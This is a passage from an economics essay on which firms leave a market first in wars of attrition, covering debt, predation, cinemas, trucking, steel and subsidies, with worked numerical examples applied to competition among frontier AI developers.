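It isn't obvious, though, why the poorer firm can't raise money, since investors should be willing to finance the wait if winning is worth $100 billion. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) offer an explanation in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*. In their model, investors can't verify how much a firm has earned, so its managers could keep some of the profit and report a bad year. To discourage this, the investors threaten to withhold further money after a bad year. The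 threat also gives a rival a reason to cause bad years, because they could cut off the firm's funding.

Suppose a rival can spend $2 billion on price cuts that raise a developer's chance of a bad year from 30% to 70%. If investors withdraw after every bad year, the price cuts make the developer's closure 40 percentage points more likely. If the closure is worth $10 billion to the rival, its expected gain is $4 billion, twice what the price cuts cost. Now suppose the investors commit to renewing their funding 60% of the time after a bad year. The rival's expected gain falls to $1.6 billion, which is less than the price cuts cost. This commitment protects the developer, but it also gives the developer's managers less to fear from reporting a bad year.

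This is an advantage of Kornai's soft budget constraint, because rivals that expect a firm to be rescued also have less reason to try to prolong its losses. A developer that has to raise new money every year is more exposed to this tactic than a division that a profitable parent can support. The Chinese price war of 2024 fits this pattern, but a company may also cut prices simply to win customers, which would have hurt the start-ups in the same way.

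### Debt and the order of exit

Debt can make a firm leave even when it still has cash. Suppose two developers each burn $20 billion a year competing for the usual $100 billion prize, and one of them owes $50 billion at 10% interest. Its shareholders must put in $25 billion a year to keep it in the contest. Half of the prize would go to the lenders if it won, and the shareholders could leave the company to the lenders and owe nothing more if it lost. The shareholders are paying $25 billion a year for a chance at $50 billion, so they will stay only if the rival has at least a 50% chance of leaving each year. Without the debt, a 20% chance would be enough.

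He and Matvos (2012), in *Debt and Creative Destruction*, study a war of attrition between firms that differ in productivity and debt. They also find that debt makes firms more willing to leave. In a declining industry, where the fight for survival wastes resources, they think earlier exits can benefit society so much that a government might do well to subsidise corporate debt. They count an earlier exit as a gain and don't consider how carefully an indebted firm behaves before it leaves.

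*The Impact of Debt Financing on Entry and Exit in a Duopoly* (Lambrecht, 2001) examines how debt affects the order in which two competitors leave, which needn't follow efficiency. If the developer with $50 billion of debt had somewhat lower operating costs than its rival, its shareholders could still be the first to give up. Its lenders might be able to prevent that by forgiving part of the debt, which may be better for them if they would recover little once the developer had left. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the debt and how easily the holders can agree.

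Contracts for committed compute prolong the contest, as in the earlier example, only if a firm must keep paying after it leaves. A profitable parent company must keep paying. The shareholders of a stand-alone developer can escape the payments through bankruptcy, so for them the contract works like debt and gives them a reason to leave. But a developer that wants to give up frontier training and survive by selling applications can't escape the payments, so its position is much like the parent's.

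### Cinemas after television

The spread of television gave economists an unusually good chance to measure how long firms wait for each other to leave a market. In 1950 fewer than one in ten American households had a set, and by 1960 almost nine in ten did. Most cinemas had a single screen, so they couldn't shrink as demand fell and had to either close or bear the losses.

Takahashi followed 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955, leaving out counties with more than ten cinemas. Nearly 19% of the cinemas closed. Takahashi used counties with only one cinema to estimate how television affected closures when there was no rival to outlast, and used the number of cinemas in each county in 1949 to help estimate how much competition reduced profits. Takahashi could then calculate when the cinemas would have closed if their owners had known each other's costs, and when they would have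 closed if one owner had controlled every cinema in a county.

Cinemas closed on average 2.7 years later than they would have under a single owner. About 2.6 years of this delay came from cinemas that were still covering their costs and had no reason to care that closing would help their neighbours. Only 0.1 years, or about five weeks, came from a war of attrition, in which cinemas that didn't know their rivals' costs stayed open at a loss in the hope of outlasting them. In counties with two cinemas, this part of the delay was about eight weeks.

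Five weeks is a short delay, but demand was falling fast, so each month of waiting cost a cinema more than the last and the profit from outlasting rivals shrank. When Takahashi simulated the same cinemas with constant demand, the delay caused by not knowing rivals' costs rose to more than a year on average, and to 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas. This simulated result suggests that firms in a market with better prospects, such as AI, might hold out for much longer.

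The study supports the idea that firms wait for each other to leave, but is weaker evidence about which firm leaves first. The data contained little about individual cinemas, so Takahashi assumed that they differed only in costs nobody else could see, which meant that those with the highest costs closed first in the model. The exit rates fit the idea that firms are less willing to wait when they have more competitors. About 9.5% of the cinemas with no local competitor closed, compared with 13.7% where there were two cinemas and 15.1% where there were three.

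A large company can hold on for much longer than five weeks. Takahashi cites the American bookseller Borders, which competed with Barnes & Noble while both were losing customers to Amazon. Borders began losing money in 2006, yet it still had 511 superstores in 2009, only 17 fewer than in 2005. It went bankrupt in 2011, and analysts at Credit Suisse expected Barnes & Noble to take more than half of its business. Unlike a single-screen cinema, Borders could have shrunk one shop at a time, but it hardly did so.

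### Truckers after deregulation

High costs and a lack of money often go together, since an inefficient firm loses money and has to borrow. To separate their effects, a researcher needs firms that took on debt before the trouble began. American trucking had such firms in 1980, when Congress removed most of the controls that had kept prices high and new competitors out.

*Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest* (Zingales, 1998) compared carriers' debts before deregulation with their survival afterwards. Heavily indebted carriers were less likely to survive than similarly efficient carriers with less debt. So some efficient carriers probably failed because of their debts.

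The effect was stronger in the less competitive part of the industry, where carriers combine small shipments from many customers and need a network of terminals to sort them. The long-purse theory would predict this, because driving out a rival is more valuable when few others can take its place. Indebted carriers also invested less and charged lower prices per ton-mile. Rivals may have been undercutting them deliberately, or customers may have demanded a discount from a carrier that might go out of business.

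Measures of efficiency are never complete, and a badly run carrier might have borrowed more for reasons they miss. Still, the trucking study gives more direct evidence on the order of exit than the cinema study does, because it links survival to a difference between firms that Zingales could observe. The evidence here is therefore better for the view that the firm with the least money leaves first than for the view that the firm with the highest costs does.

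### Shakeouts in growing markets

Cinemas were losing their audience, whereas demand for AI is growing, but firms can fail in a growing market too. The number of American tyre makers rose to well over 200 in the early 1920s and then fell steeply, even though people were buying more cars. *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the fall to an invention that made large-scale production cheaper. Firms that learned to use it expanded, and their extra output pushed the price down until the others could no longer cover their costs.

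Suppose twenty firms each sell five units at $10, and each unit costs them $9. Eight of the firms then master a new method that lets each of them make twenty units at $5 each. Those eight can now supply 160 units, while the whole industry sold 100 before. If the price falls to $7, customers buy 60% more units and spend 12% more in total, but the other twelve firms would lose $2 on every unit and have to leave.

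These twelve firms have the highest costs, so the prediction about who leaves first is the same as Fudenberg and Tirole's. But here no firm is waiting for another to leave. The eight successful firms make $2 a unit as soon as the price settles, so they don't need to outlast the others to become profitable. If AI developers started to leave while the leaders were making good profits, the race would look more like the tyre industry than a war of attrition.

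Jovanovic and MacDonald assume so many firms that none can affect the price by itself. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) adapts their model to an industry with few firms. In that version, the shakeout is usually gradual, and small firms may stay for a time because any of them might still make the discovery that would make it large. In an extreme case, a firm can produce nothing until it makes that discovery, so the hope of making it is the only reason to enter. Similarly, the developers in the earlier example keep spending because each thinks it has a small chance of a breakthrough.

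Beraja and Buera also examined venture-backed firms in 155 digital and AI industries. In the median industry, a firm near the top of the size range was 40 times as large as one near the bottom. For American car makers, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked, just before that industry's long shakeout. In almost all 155 industries, the number of active firms had peaked only in recent years. Most of these firms don't train frontier models, so the figures describe the wider AI business better than the frontier race. But they suggest that the conditions for a shakeout can exist while an industry is still young.

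Growth therefore makes the survivor's prize in a frontier race larger, which gives a losing firm more reason to wait. It also rewards developers that find cheaper ways to train and run models, and their lower prices can drive out competitors.

In Beraja and Buera's model, the small firms have high costs, and the large firms never leave because the analysis is limited to equilibria in which they stay. Abbring and colleagues similarly assume that the better firm is at least as profitable as its rival in every state of demand. If a small firm can survive on revenue too low to support a large one, that assumption fails, and the largest firm may leave first.

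## The view that the largest firm leaves first

In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) model a shrinking market in which the large firm always leaves while the small one stays, the case that Beraja and Buera exclude. The firms have the same cost per unit, and each must either run its whole plant or close it. As the market shrinks, a small plant can survive for longer than a large one. Both firms can foresee this, so the large firm leaves as soon as the two of them start losing money.

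### A shrinking market, year by year

Suppose a large firm has 2 units of capacity and a small firm has 1. Running a unit costs $1 billion a year. The price of a unit's yearly output, in billions of dollars, is A minus the total capacity in use, where A measures the strength of demand. A starts at 6 and falls steadily by 1 a year, and both firms know this. The table shows how much each firm would be making, in billions of dollars a year, at the end of each year.

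| Years passed | A | Large firm, both open | Small firm, both open | Large firm alone | Small firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

From year 2, both firms lose money if both stay. The large firm would lose money from year 3 even if it had the market to itself, so it will certainly be gone by then. The small firm could carry on alone until year 4, and would make $0.5 billion in that last year.

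Now suppose both firms are still open at year 2.5. The small firm will lose $0.375 billion by year 3 if it stays, which is less than the $0.5 billion it will make afterwards, so it stays. The large firm can work this out. It would lose $0.75 billion by waiting until year 3 and gain nothing, so it leaves at year 2.5.

At year 2, the small firm therefore has to hold out for only six months, at a cost of $0.125 billion, and will then make $1.125 billion alone. It will certainly stay, so the large firm has no reason to wait and leaves at year 2. The small firm makes $2 billion over the next two years. Neither firm ever loses money, because both can foresee that the large firm would give up first.

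The large firm might threaten to stay until year 3 regardless. If the small firm believed this, it would leave at year 2 and the large firm would make $1 billion. But if the small firm stayed anyway, the large firm would lose money by carrying out the threat. Economists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it doesn't depend on threats of this kind. Only the equilibrium in which the large firm leaves first is subgame perfect.

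### The prediction in a laboratory

*Small is Successful!?* (Erlei and Springmann, 2006) tested the prediction on 40 participants at a German university, because people don't always reason backwards well. The firms had capacities of 10 and 17 and the same cost per unit, and demand fell every period. In theory, the large firm should leave in period 4 and the small one should stay until period 11. About 78% of the large firms left in period 4, and another 16% left in the next two periods, perhaps after trying to make the small firm give up. Almost 94% of the small firms stayed until period 11.

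The result was much less stable when the small firm could run out of credit. Erlei and Springmann limited the small firm's accumulated losses to 14 and the large firm's to 75, so in theory either firm could leave first. The small firm now left in period 4 or 5 in 59% of cases. As the long-purse theory predicts, being able to survive alone for longer helped the small firm less if it couldn't cover its losses while both firms were competing.

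Players' earlier experience also affected how often small firms left early. Half of the participants had already played the game without credit limits, in which the small firms had done better. In this group, 81% of the small firms left early, compared with 37% in the group that started with the limits. Erlei and Springmann suggest that players who had done badly as large firms wanted to get even. Executives could have similar motives, which would make the order of exit harder to predict from the companies' accounts.

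### Shrinking instead of closing

Many firms can close part of their capacity and keep the rest. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990), in *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, showed that in this case the larger firm still cuts capacity first. It shrinks until it is the same size as its smaller rival, and then the two shrink together.

In the example, the large firm should start cutting capacity immediately, while it is still making money. If both firms are at full capacity after a year, the price is $2 billion a unit and the large firm makes $2 billion a year. If it has cut its capacity to 1.5 by then, the price is $2.5 billion and it makes $2.25 billion. The small firm wouldn't gain by cutting, because it has fewer units on which to earn the higher price. By year 2 the large firm is down to a capacity of 1, and each firm makes $1 billion a year. At full capacity, both would only have broken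 even.

When the large firm cuts capacity, the small firm gains more than the large firm does. After the first year, the cut raises the large firm's profit by $0.25 billion a year and the small firm's by $0.5 billion. Ghemawat and Nalebuff describe capacity reduction as a public good that private firms must provide. Each firm would like the others to do the cutting, and may keep surplus capacity at a loss to make its competitors withdraw sooner.

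With more than two firms, the largest shrinks to the size of the second largest, then both shrink to the size of the third, and so on. The firms become more similar in size, whereas in the all-or-nothing version they leave one at a time, largest first. In a race between AI developers, this would mean that the largest cuts back first but doesn't necessarily leave.

Erlei and Springmann tested this version too. The large firms cut production more slowly than the theory predicted, as if they saw their starting size as natural and were defending it. They produced 13.7 units on average in the first period, against a predicted 10, and 7.0 by the fifth, close to the small firms' 6.1. Overproduction also drove some players out too soon. About a quarter left earlier than predicted, and in roughly three-quarters of those cases the rival had just produced more than its equilibrium amount.

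### What reverses the order

A large firm can outlast a small one if its costs are low enough. In the example, a firm alone in the market breaks even when A equals its capacity plus its unit cost. That sum is 3 for the large firm and 2 for the small one, and the firm with the lower sum survives. The large firm's unit cost would have to be zero for the two sums to be equal. Even a firm 20% larger than the small one would need unit costs 20% lower to match it.

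The example exaggerates the problem for markets where extra output lowers the price less. But Ghemawat and Nalebuff's calculations also suggested that the cost advantage a large firm needs may be "surprisingly substantial".

Who leaves first also depends on the firms' costs. In *Essays on exit*, Hunsaker allows firms to leave part of their capacity idle and gives them a more detailed cost structure. When the cost parameters are small, the original result holds and the large firm leaves first, whether the firms compete by setting prices or by choosing quantities. In a middle range, the large firm still leaves first if they compete on quantities, but the small firm may leave first if they compete on prices. When the parameters are relatively large, the small firm may leave first. AI developers compete in both ways, since they publish prices but also decide years ahead how much computing capacity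 to build.

The large firm could also buy the small one and close it. Erlei and Springmann cite a model by Filson and Songsamphant in which such a purchase may raise the firms' total profits. It wouldn't raise them in the all-or-nothing example, because the small firm makes $2 billion as the survivor and the large one would make only $1 billion. A buyer that could close part of its own plant afterwards would have more to gain.

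Whinston's *Exit with Multiplant Firms* (1988) found that when firms have several plants, no natural version of the size prediction holds, and that predicting which firm will close which plants often requires detailed knowledge of the industry.

To see why, suppose the large firm in the example has two plants with a capacity of 1 each. It can close one and become identical to its rival, after which neither firm's size helps it outlast the other. If the plants have capacities of 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the firm could close the bigger one and keep the smaller one, which could survive alone until year 4.5, half a year longer than the rival's plant. The firm that started out larger might then be the last one left, with a quarter of its original capacity.

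Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, found that most of the firms leaving 30 chemical markets were small, but that large companies with several plants were more likely to close a plant of any given size. Whether the largest firms appear to leave first can therefore depend on whether one counts companies or plants.

### Uncertain demand and known differences

The small firm's advantage in the example comes from knowing that its rival must be gone by year 3. Suppose instead that demand stops falling at year 2.5, leaving A at 3.5 forever. The large firm then loses $1 billion a year while both stay, and the small firm loses $0.5 billion. Alone, the large firm would make $1 billion a year and the small one $1.5 billion. Either could survive alone indefinitely, so there is no final date to reason back from, and the two are in an ordinary war of attrition.

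The small firm is still stronger, because it loses less while it waits and would gain more by winning. Under Myatt's argument, the large firm would probably still leave first. But that prediction now depends on small doubts about whether a rival can ever leave, instead of on the certainty that the market will become too small for the large firm.

Murto (2004) studied a version of Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model in which demand moves unpredictably. *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2023) reports Murto's finding that the firm with less to gain by liquidating may leave first, even though it would seem the more durable one. That firm is waiting for demand to fall far enough to force its rival out. If demand can also recover or stay at a middling level, the firm may lose money for years while it waits, so it may do better to leave if its rival seems determined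 to stay.

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, argue that uncertainty can shorten the contest, though it might be expected to make firms hesitate and so prolong it. They find that if profits vary randomly and the two firms' exit values differ even slightly, there is no equilibrium in which the firms are unsure at what point the other will leave. One firm leaves when conditions reach a certain point, and the other expects this.

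To see roughly why, suppose two developers are alike except that one could leave with $40 billion and the other with $10 billion. As the market worsens, leaving becomes attractive to the first while the second is still better off staying. The first can't hope that the second is about to quit, so it leaves without waiting rather than keep losing money. If their exit values were equal, leaving would become attractive to both at the same time, and each could hope that the other would go.

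Décamps and his co-authors think Georgiadis and colleagues went too far in ruling out attrition between unequal firms. They construct an equilibrium in which the firm with the lower exit value has some chance of leaving each time the market falls to one particular level. The other firm waits because its rival might go first, but it will certainly leave if the market falls further. This equilibrium exists as long as the exit values aren't too far apart. A second paper, *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2024), gives an example in which no other kind of equilibrium exists.

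So if one developer obviously has much better alternatives than another, it could leave quickly, and a long contest is more likely between developers that are nearly alike. According to Décamps and colleagues, outsiders could recognise such a contest by the two firms' share prices, which should move in opposite directions because a change in the market that brings one firm closer to leaving makes the other more likely to win. This could be tested once more developers are publicly traded. In all these models, however, each firm knows the other's finances, and secrecy about costs can keep both firms waiting even when one is much weaker.

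### What size means for an AI developer

In Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model, a firm's size is the capacity it has to keep paying for until it leaves. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is probably the computing capacity it pays for. The number of users is a less accurate measure, since a popular chatbot may need little computing power per user. A parent company's wealth doesn't count as size in this sense, because Google's advertising profits let it keep paying for longer but don't make a frontier model more expensive to run.

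Developers use that capacity to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. The cost of running models grows with sales, but a frontier training run costs about the same however many people use the model. This gives a developer with more customers an advantage that the large firm in the example lacks.

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, and both keep 40 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to run their models. One sells $30 billion a year and the other $15 billion. The larger makes a profit of $2 billion, while the smaller loses $4 billion and would probably leave first. But if the larger one spends $20 billion on training without increasing its sales, it loses $8 billion a year, twice as much as its rival. Size is then a weakness, as in the 1985 model. Which firm leaves first therefore depends largely on whether the biggest training budgets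 bring in enough extra revenue to pay for themselves.

Committed compute also changes the prediction. Suppose the large firm in the original example must pay for its capacity until year 5 whether it stays or leaves. Leaving would then save it nothing, so it will keep selling as long as the price is above zero, which is until year 3 if both firms stay open. To outlast it, the small firm would have to lose $0.5 billion between years 2 and 3 for the chance to make $0.5 billion the year after. If money earns any interest, that isn't worth doing, so the small firm leaves first, at year 2, reversing the original order of exit.

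A large order for computing power can therefore threaten rivals as well as burden the developer, but only if the developer can afford to keep paying and can't escape the contract by reselling the capacity or going bankrupt. The total a developer has promised to spend is a poor guide to when it will leave unless the contract terms are also known.

Chips that a developer can rent out are more like the capacity in the 1990 model, because the developer can give up some of them and keep the rest. On that model, the biggest developer should cut back first. SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1 looks somewhat like this. It also resembles Whinston's case of a company with several plants, since SpaceX could choose which site to give up.

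But renting chips to a competitor doesn't reduce the industry's capacity. If the large firm in the example rents one unit to the small firm, they exchange sizes. The total is still 3, so the price doesn't rise, and the formerly small firm now has the larger capacity to keep in use. The owner earns rent, so it may do well even if the market for AI models stays overcrowded. The 1990 model's explanation of how shrinking restores an industry's profits would apply only if the chips went to some other use or were switched off.

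A developer can also shrink only so far and still be in the race. If it halves the number of chips it runs for customers, it can still serve about half of them, but if it halves its largest training run, it gets a weaker model that it may have to sell at a much lower price or give away. The business of running models can therefore shrink gradually, while frontier training is closer to the all-or-nothing plant of 1985. A developer might cut back for several years and then suddenly stop frontier training when the next model becomes too expensive.

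### When demand grows

Ghemawat and Nalebuff wrote about declining industries, but demand for AI is growing. If it grows fast enough, there is no date on which the large firm must leave. Suppose A is 3.5 and rises by 0.5 a year. Both firms are losing money now, but they will break even together within a year and then make profits. The large firm would lose only $0.5 billion while it waited and the small one $0.25 billion, so neither should leave.

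The assumption that firms never expand also fails. The small firm in the example lasts longer because it stays small, but in a growing market it would want to build more capacity and would then face costs like the large firm's. A small AI developer may have to expand its training, since it could otherwise fall behind the frontier.

New competitors are also more likely in a growing industry than in a declining one. Erlei and Springmann cite a result by Ruiz-Aliseda that no firm enters a declining industry, however few firms remain. In a growing one, an exit may make room for another firm. Beraja and Buera find that firms can have especially strong reasons to enter right before a shakeout, and that the number of firms can rise gradually, with several periods of entry and exit. Their model also gives large firms lower unit costs, whereas Ghemawat and Nalebuff's basic case assumes equal costs.

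The largest firm can leave first even when sales are growing, because the result depends on the gap between demand and costs. Suppose A rises by 1 a year while the cost of a unit rises by $2 billion a year. After two years, the industry's revenue has grown from $9 billion to $15 billion a year. Yet every profit and loss is the same as in the table, so the large firm still leaves at year 2. An AI market could behave like a declining one if each generation of models cost so much more than the last that revenue couldn't keep up.

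However, developers' costs may be rising largely because they are competing with each other. If unit costs stopped rising as soon as one firm left, and demand then held steady, the survivor in the last example would make $2 billion a year indefinitely, whether it was the large firm or the small one. The large firm would no longer have to leave by year 3, so the small firm couldn't win just by waiting until then.

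## Steel: which plants and firms closed first

Many steel plants closed in the 1970s and 1980s, so economists could compare them with those that stayed open and test whether size or cost decides the order of exit. Cost predicted closures better than the owner's size did. Companies with other sources of income also seem to have closed plants more readily than specialists did, the opposite of what the long-purse theory would suggest.

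### The decline of the integrated works

An integrated steelworks makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turns the iron into steel. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) reports that US steel production fell from 130 million tons in 1960 to 110 million in 2000, while employment fell much further, from about 500,000 to 100,000. In the worst period, which began in the early 1970s, the value of shipments fell by more than half in about a decade.

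Europe's steel industry cut jobs faster than capacity. *Barriers to exit in the steel sector* (Rimini, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) reports that capacity in the twelve countries of the European Community fell by 15% between 1980 and 1988, from 222 million tonnes to 188 million, while employment fell by almost 40%, from 672,000 to 409,000.

### American plants

Deily (1988), in *The Impact of Firm Characteristics on Plant Closing Decisions*, studied 49 American plants that belonged to integrated steel companies in 1976. By the end of 1987, 21 of them had closed or lost most of their capacity. A plant's location, products, size, furnace type and equipment age were enough to classify 86% of the plants correctly, compared with 57% for guessing that every plant would stay open.

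Plants near a coast closed more often, since imported steel was cheaper to deliver there. Plants that made bars, beams and other heavy shapes also closed more often. They faced new low-cost competitors and sold to shrinking industries such as shipbuilding. Small plants, which generally had higher costs, were also more likely to close.

The size of the company that owned the plant had no clear effect, and Deily concluded that Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model, in which the largest firm leaves first, didn't explain the closures. In *Exit Strategies and Plant-Closing Decisions* (1991), Deily was more cautious and found that the plants' own characteristics explained much of the pattern, but that firm size may have had some effect. Steel is an imperfect test of the model because the model's basic case gives both firms the same cost per unit, whereas large steel plants were cheaper to run.

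The 1988 paper explained which plants closed much better than it explained when they closed. Among the plants that closed, the characteristics of the plants and their owners explained little about the order. The study is therefore good evidence about who survives a long decline but weak evidence about who leaves first.

Deily also tested whether companies with profitable businesses outside steel used those profits to keep weak plants open, and found no sign that they did. These companies seemed more likely than steel specialists to close plants, though the effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. Specialists may have kept plants open because their managers had no other business to run, or because the expense of closing a plant might have bankrupted them.

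### British foundries

The same pattern was clearer in the British steel castings industry, which makes machine parts by pouring molten steel into moulds. Baden-Fuller (1990), in *Competition and Co-operation*, used company accounts and interviews to follow its decline. Output fell from 268,000 tonnes in 1975 to 115,000 in 1983, and the workforce from 21,300 to 8,600. At first most firms expected a recovery, and between 1975 and 1977 the industry raised capital spending from 4% of turnover to more than 6%, even though orders were falling.

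When the losses came, the two largest firms, Lloyd and Weir, made the first large cuts. Between 1978 and 1981 they closed three plants with nearly 7% of the industry's capacity, and their market share fell from 41% in 1975 to 24% in 1981. This resembles Ghemawat and Nalebuff's 1990 model, in which the largest firm shrinks first. But the plants they closed weren't the least profitable in the industry, and the firms' managers complained that "the wrong plants were closing".

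The large firms then tried to pay the small ones to leave. The merchant bank Lazard organised a scheme in which the government and some of the firms that stayed paid firms that closed a plant about 30% of the plant's annual sales. Under an agreement of February 1983, firms closed 36,700 tonnes of capacity, or 14% of the industry's 1975 total. Companies with several plants closed 23,700 tonnes, and other diversified companies closed 12,300. Only one independent firm with a single plant took part, and it closed 700 tonnes. The scheme also delayed some closures, because firms that had already planned to close a plant waited for the money.

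Profitability affected which plants closed, but much less than one might expect. Of the eight plants in Baden-Fuller's figures that closed in 1982–83, five had been losing cash in 1980–81, compared with eight of the 28 that stayed open. Yet Lloyd closed a large plant whose cash flow was 4.1% of sales, while twelve plants that were less profitable stayed open. The engineering group GKN closed a small plant that had been more profitable than 21 of the 28.

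The cost of closing helps to explain this. Some independent firms showed Baden-Fuller their calculations, in which closing would cost more than the scheme offered. Some diversified companies expected closing to cost almost nothing. They had more experience of closing plants and could move some staff to other businesses. Several small firms had not calculated the cost, because they considered closure "unthinkable".

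Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Exit from Declining Industries and the Case of Steel Castings*, attributes the difference to conflicts between owners, managers and creditors. To see how such a conflict can keep a plant open, suppose a foundry loses £0.5 million a year and would cost £3 million to close. If the interest rate is 10% and the losses will never end, staying open costs the equivalent of £5 million today, so a rich owner should close it. An independent firm with only £2 million left can't pay the full closing cost, and its shareholders would lose their £2 million immediately if it closed. If it stays open, it can last four years, and they can't lose more than that £2 million. Demand might also recover, so they prefer to wait. The creditors would do better if the firm closed while it still had money, but they don't make that decision.

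Debt had the opposite effect on the developer that owed $50 billion, because its shareholders had to put in new money for it to stay. The foundry's shareholders are instead spending money that would otherwise go towards the firm's debts and closing costs. A firm short of money may therefore leave early if it needs new investment to continue, but stay too long if it can keep going by using up what it already has.

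Some of the industry's old leaders had left by 1988. British Steel left during the Lazard scheme. Weir sold its castings business in 1986 to William Cook, a firm that had recently produced about 2% of the industry's output. Cook had cut its costs and modernised while others waited for the scheme, and it persuaded banks and others to support its expansion. By the end of 1988 its share of output was more than 30%. Here a small, efficient firm took over a much larger one, whereas Wheeler fears takeovers in which rich companies absorb weak ones.

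### Why both theories can be partly right

Lieberman found that in 30 chemical markets, large companies with several plants were more likely to close a plant of any given size, which supports the view that large firms cut first. But small plants closed more often than large ones, which supports the view that high costs lead to exit.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose small firms own mostly small plants and large firms own mostly large ones.

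| Owner | Small plants that close | Large plants that close | All plants that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 36 of 90 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 37 of 100 |
| Large firms | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 22 of 100 |

Large firms are more likely than small firms to close a plant of a given size, whether small or large. Their plants still close less often overall, because most of those plants are large and so have low costs. Large firms are also less likely to leave the market, since a company with five plants has to close all five to leave.

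This may be why worldwide steel data seem to contradict Lieberman. Rimini and colleagues estimate that a plant has a 21% chance of closing within 30 years if its owner has other plants, and 27% if it is the owner's only one. But this comparison doesn't account for plant size, which matters far more. The chance is 48% for plants with capacity below 0.5 million tonnes a year and 1% for those above 2 million.

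A plant's costs predict its survival better than its owner's size does. Owner size helps to explain who cuts back when plants have similar costs, because a company with several plants gains at its remaining ones from the higher prices that follow a closure. For an AI developer, ending frontier training is more like leaving the market than like closing one of several plants, so the steel and chemical evidence gives little reason to expect the largest developer to stop first.

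### What kept plants open

In the basic war of attrition, a firm that leaves just stops paying. The owner of a steelworks must also compensate the workers, dismantle the plant and clean up the site, so its exit value can be negative. Suppose leaving would cost $40 billion for each of the two firms that burn $20 billion a year for a $100 billion prize. Winning is then worth $140 billion more than leaving, because the winner avoids this bill. Waiting also costs less, because at 10% interest each year's delay in paying the bill saves $4 billion. Each firm's quitting rate falls from 20% to about 11% a year, and the first exit takes almost four and a half years on average instead of two and a half.

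Pensions were a particular obstacle in the United States, where few companies wanted to buy a steelmaker with large obligations to retired workers. Rimini and colleagues cite an estimate that pensions and retired workers' health care took up about 14% of the average price of a tonne of steel. In the early 2000s the government's pension insurer took over more than $8 billion of pension liabilities at five companies, which made it easier for healthier firms to buy those companies.

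Public money can speed up an industry's contraction as well as delay it. The European Community banned most steel subsidies from 1986 but still allowed aid for closing plants. More than 2 billion of roughly 5 billion ECU in state aid supported job cuts (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro).

Governments often had local reasons to keep a plant open. When Bethlehem Steel laid off thousands of workers at Lackawanna, New York, in the early 1980s, only 38% of those in a later survey had found work after three years. Deily and Gray (1991), in *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency took fewer enforcement actions against steel plants that were likely to close or were major local employers. Lighter enforcement amounted to an unbudgeted subsidy because it let the plants put off paying for cleaner equipment.

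Subsidies still keep loss-making plants open. The OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* estimates global excess capacity at 640 million tonnes in 2025 and projects 745 million by 2028. EUROMETAL's *Global steel excess capacity set to reach 745 million mt by 2028* (2026) reports that total capacity reached a record 2.445 billion tonnes in 2025, even though demand had fallen for four years in a row. In 2024 the typical Chinese steel firm received 15 times as much in subsidies, relative to its assets, as its counterparts in OECD countries.

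Steel subsidies are an example of Kornai's soft budget constraint on a very large scale, and they change which firms survive. The OECD finds that the more subsidy a steel firm receives, the less its market share depends on its costs or profits. Another OECD paper, *The drivers and impacts of subsidies to steel firms*, finds that larger, more indebted and more state-owned firms receive disproportionate support. Governments therefore often help the firms whose size or debts might otherwise make them leave. The OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* (2026) adds that support for some producers can reduce their rivals' market share and investment, so an efficient but unsubsidised firm may shrink instead.

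### Minimills and cheaper AI models

Much of the pressure on American integrated works came from minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. According to Rimini and colleagues, such a plant costs less than $300 per tonne of yearly capacity to build, compared with about $1,100 for the oxygen furnaces that integrated works use. Minimills at first made mostly cheap products. Their share of hot-rolled bar, a basic product, rose from 24% in 1977 to 81% in 2002. In 1997 they still had only about 15% of the market for sheet, which needs better steel.

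Collard-Wexler and De Loecker followed American plants from 1963 to 2002 and found that integrated works closed mainly where they competed directly with minimills. Integrated works that made sheet were much more likely to survive. As inefficient plants closed, the average productivity of the integrated works rose to match that of the minimills. In the final version of their paper, they attribute a third of the whole industry's productivity growth to the displacement of the old technology.

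Minimills' margins shrank even as they outlasted the integrated works. Their prices were about 80% above the cost of producing another tonne in 1963, but only about 10% above it in 2002. New minimills kept entering as old plants closed, so the survivors gained little. The same could happen in AI if new developers of cheap models keep appearing.

The steel case also suggests that cheap models will hurt a frontier developer most if it depends on routine work those models already do well. A developer that sells mainly to customers with harder problems might last longer, as the sheet makers did. Steel companies could also adopt the cheaper method. About 9% of firms owned both minimills and integrated works, and these firms made 43% of the industry's output. An AI developer could similarly stop frontier training and sell cheaper models.

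Steel is a weaker guide to how long the best AI developers can stay ahead. Steel products hardly changed in 40 years, so minimills had plenty of time to learn to make them. Frontier models keep improving, and a cheap model that matches today's best may be outdated in a few months. Cheap models may also depend on frontier models in a way that minimills didn't depend on integrated works. Minimills could melt old rails and appliances for decades, and could use iron made directly from ore if scrap ran short. Developers that rely on imitating frontier models could progress more slowly once nobody is training new ones.

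Plants with cheaper technology were more likely to survive in some countries but not in others. In OECD countries, Rimini and colleagues estimate that a plant with oxygen furnaces has a 65% chance of closing within 30 years, compared with 18% for one with electric furnaces. In China, the chance is 11% with oxygen furnaces and 44% with electric ones. Subsidies may partly explain the difference, though the prices of scrap, ore and electricity also vary between countries.

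## Memory chips: from many producers to three

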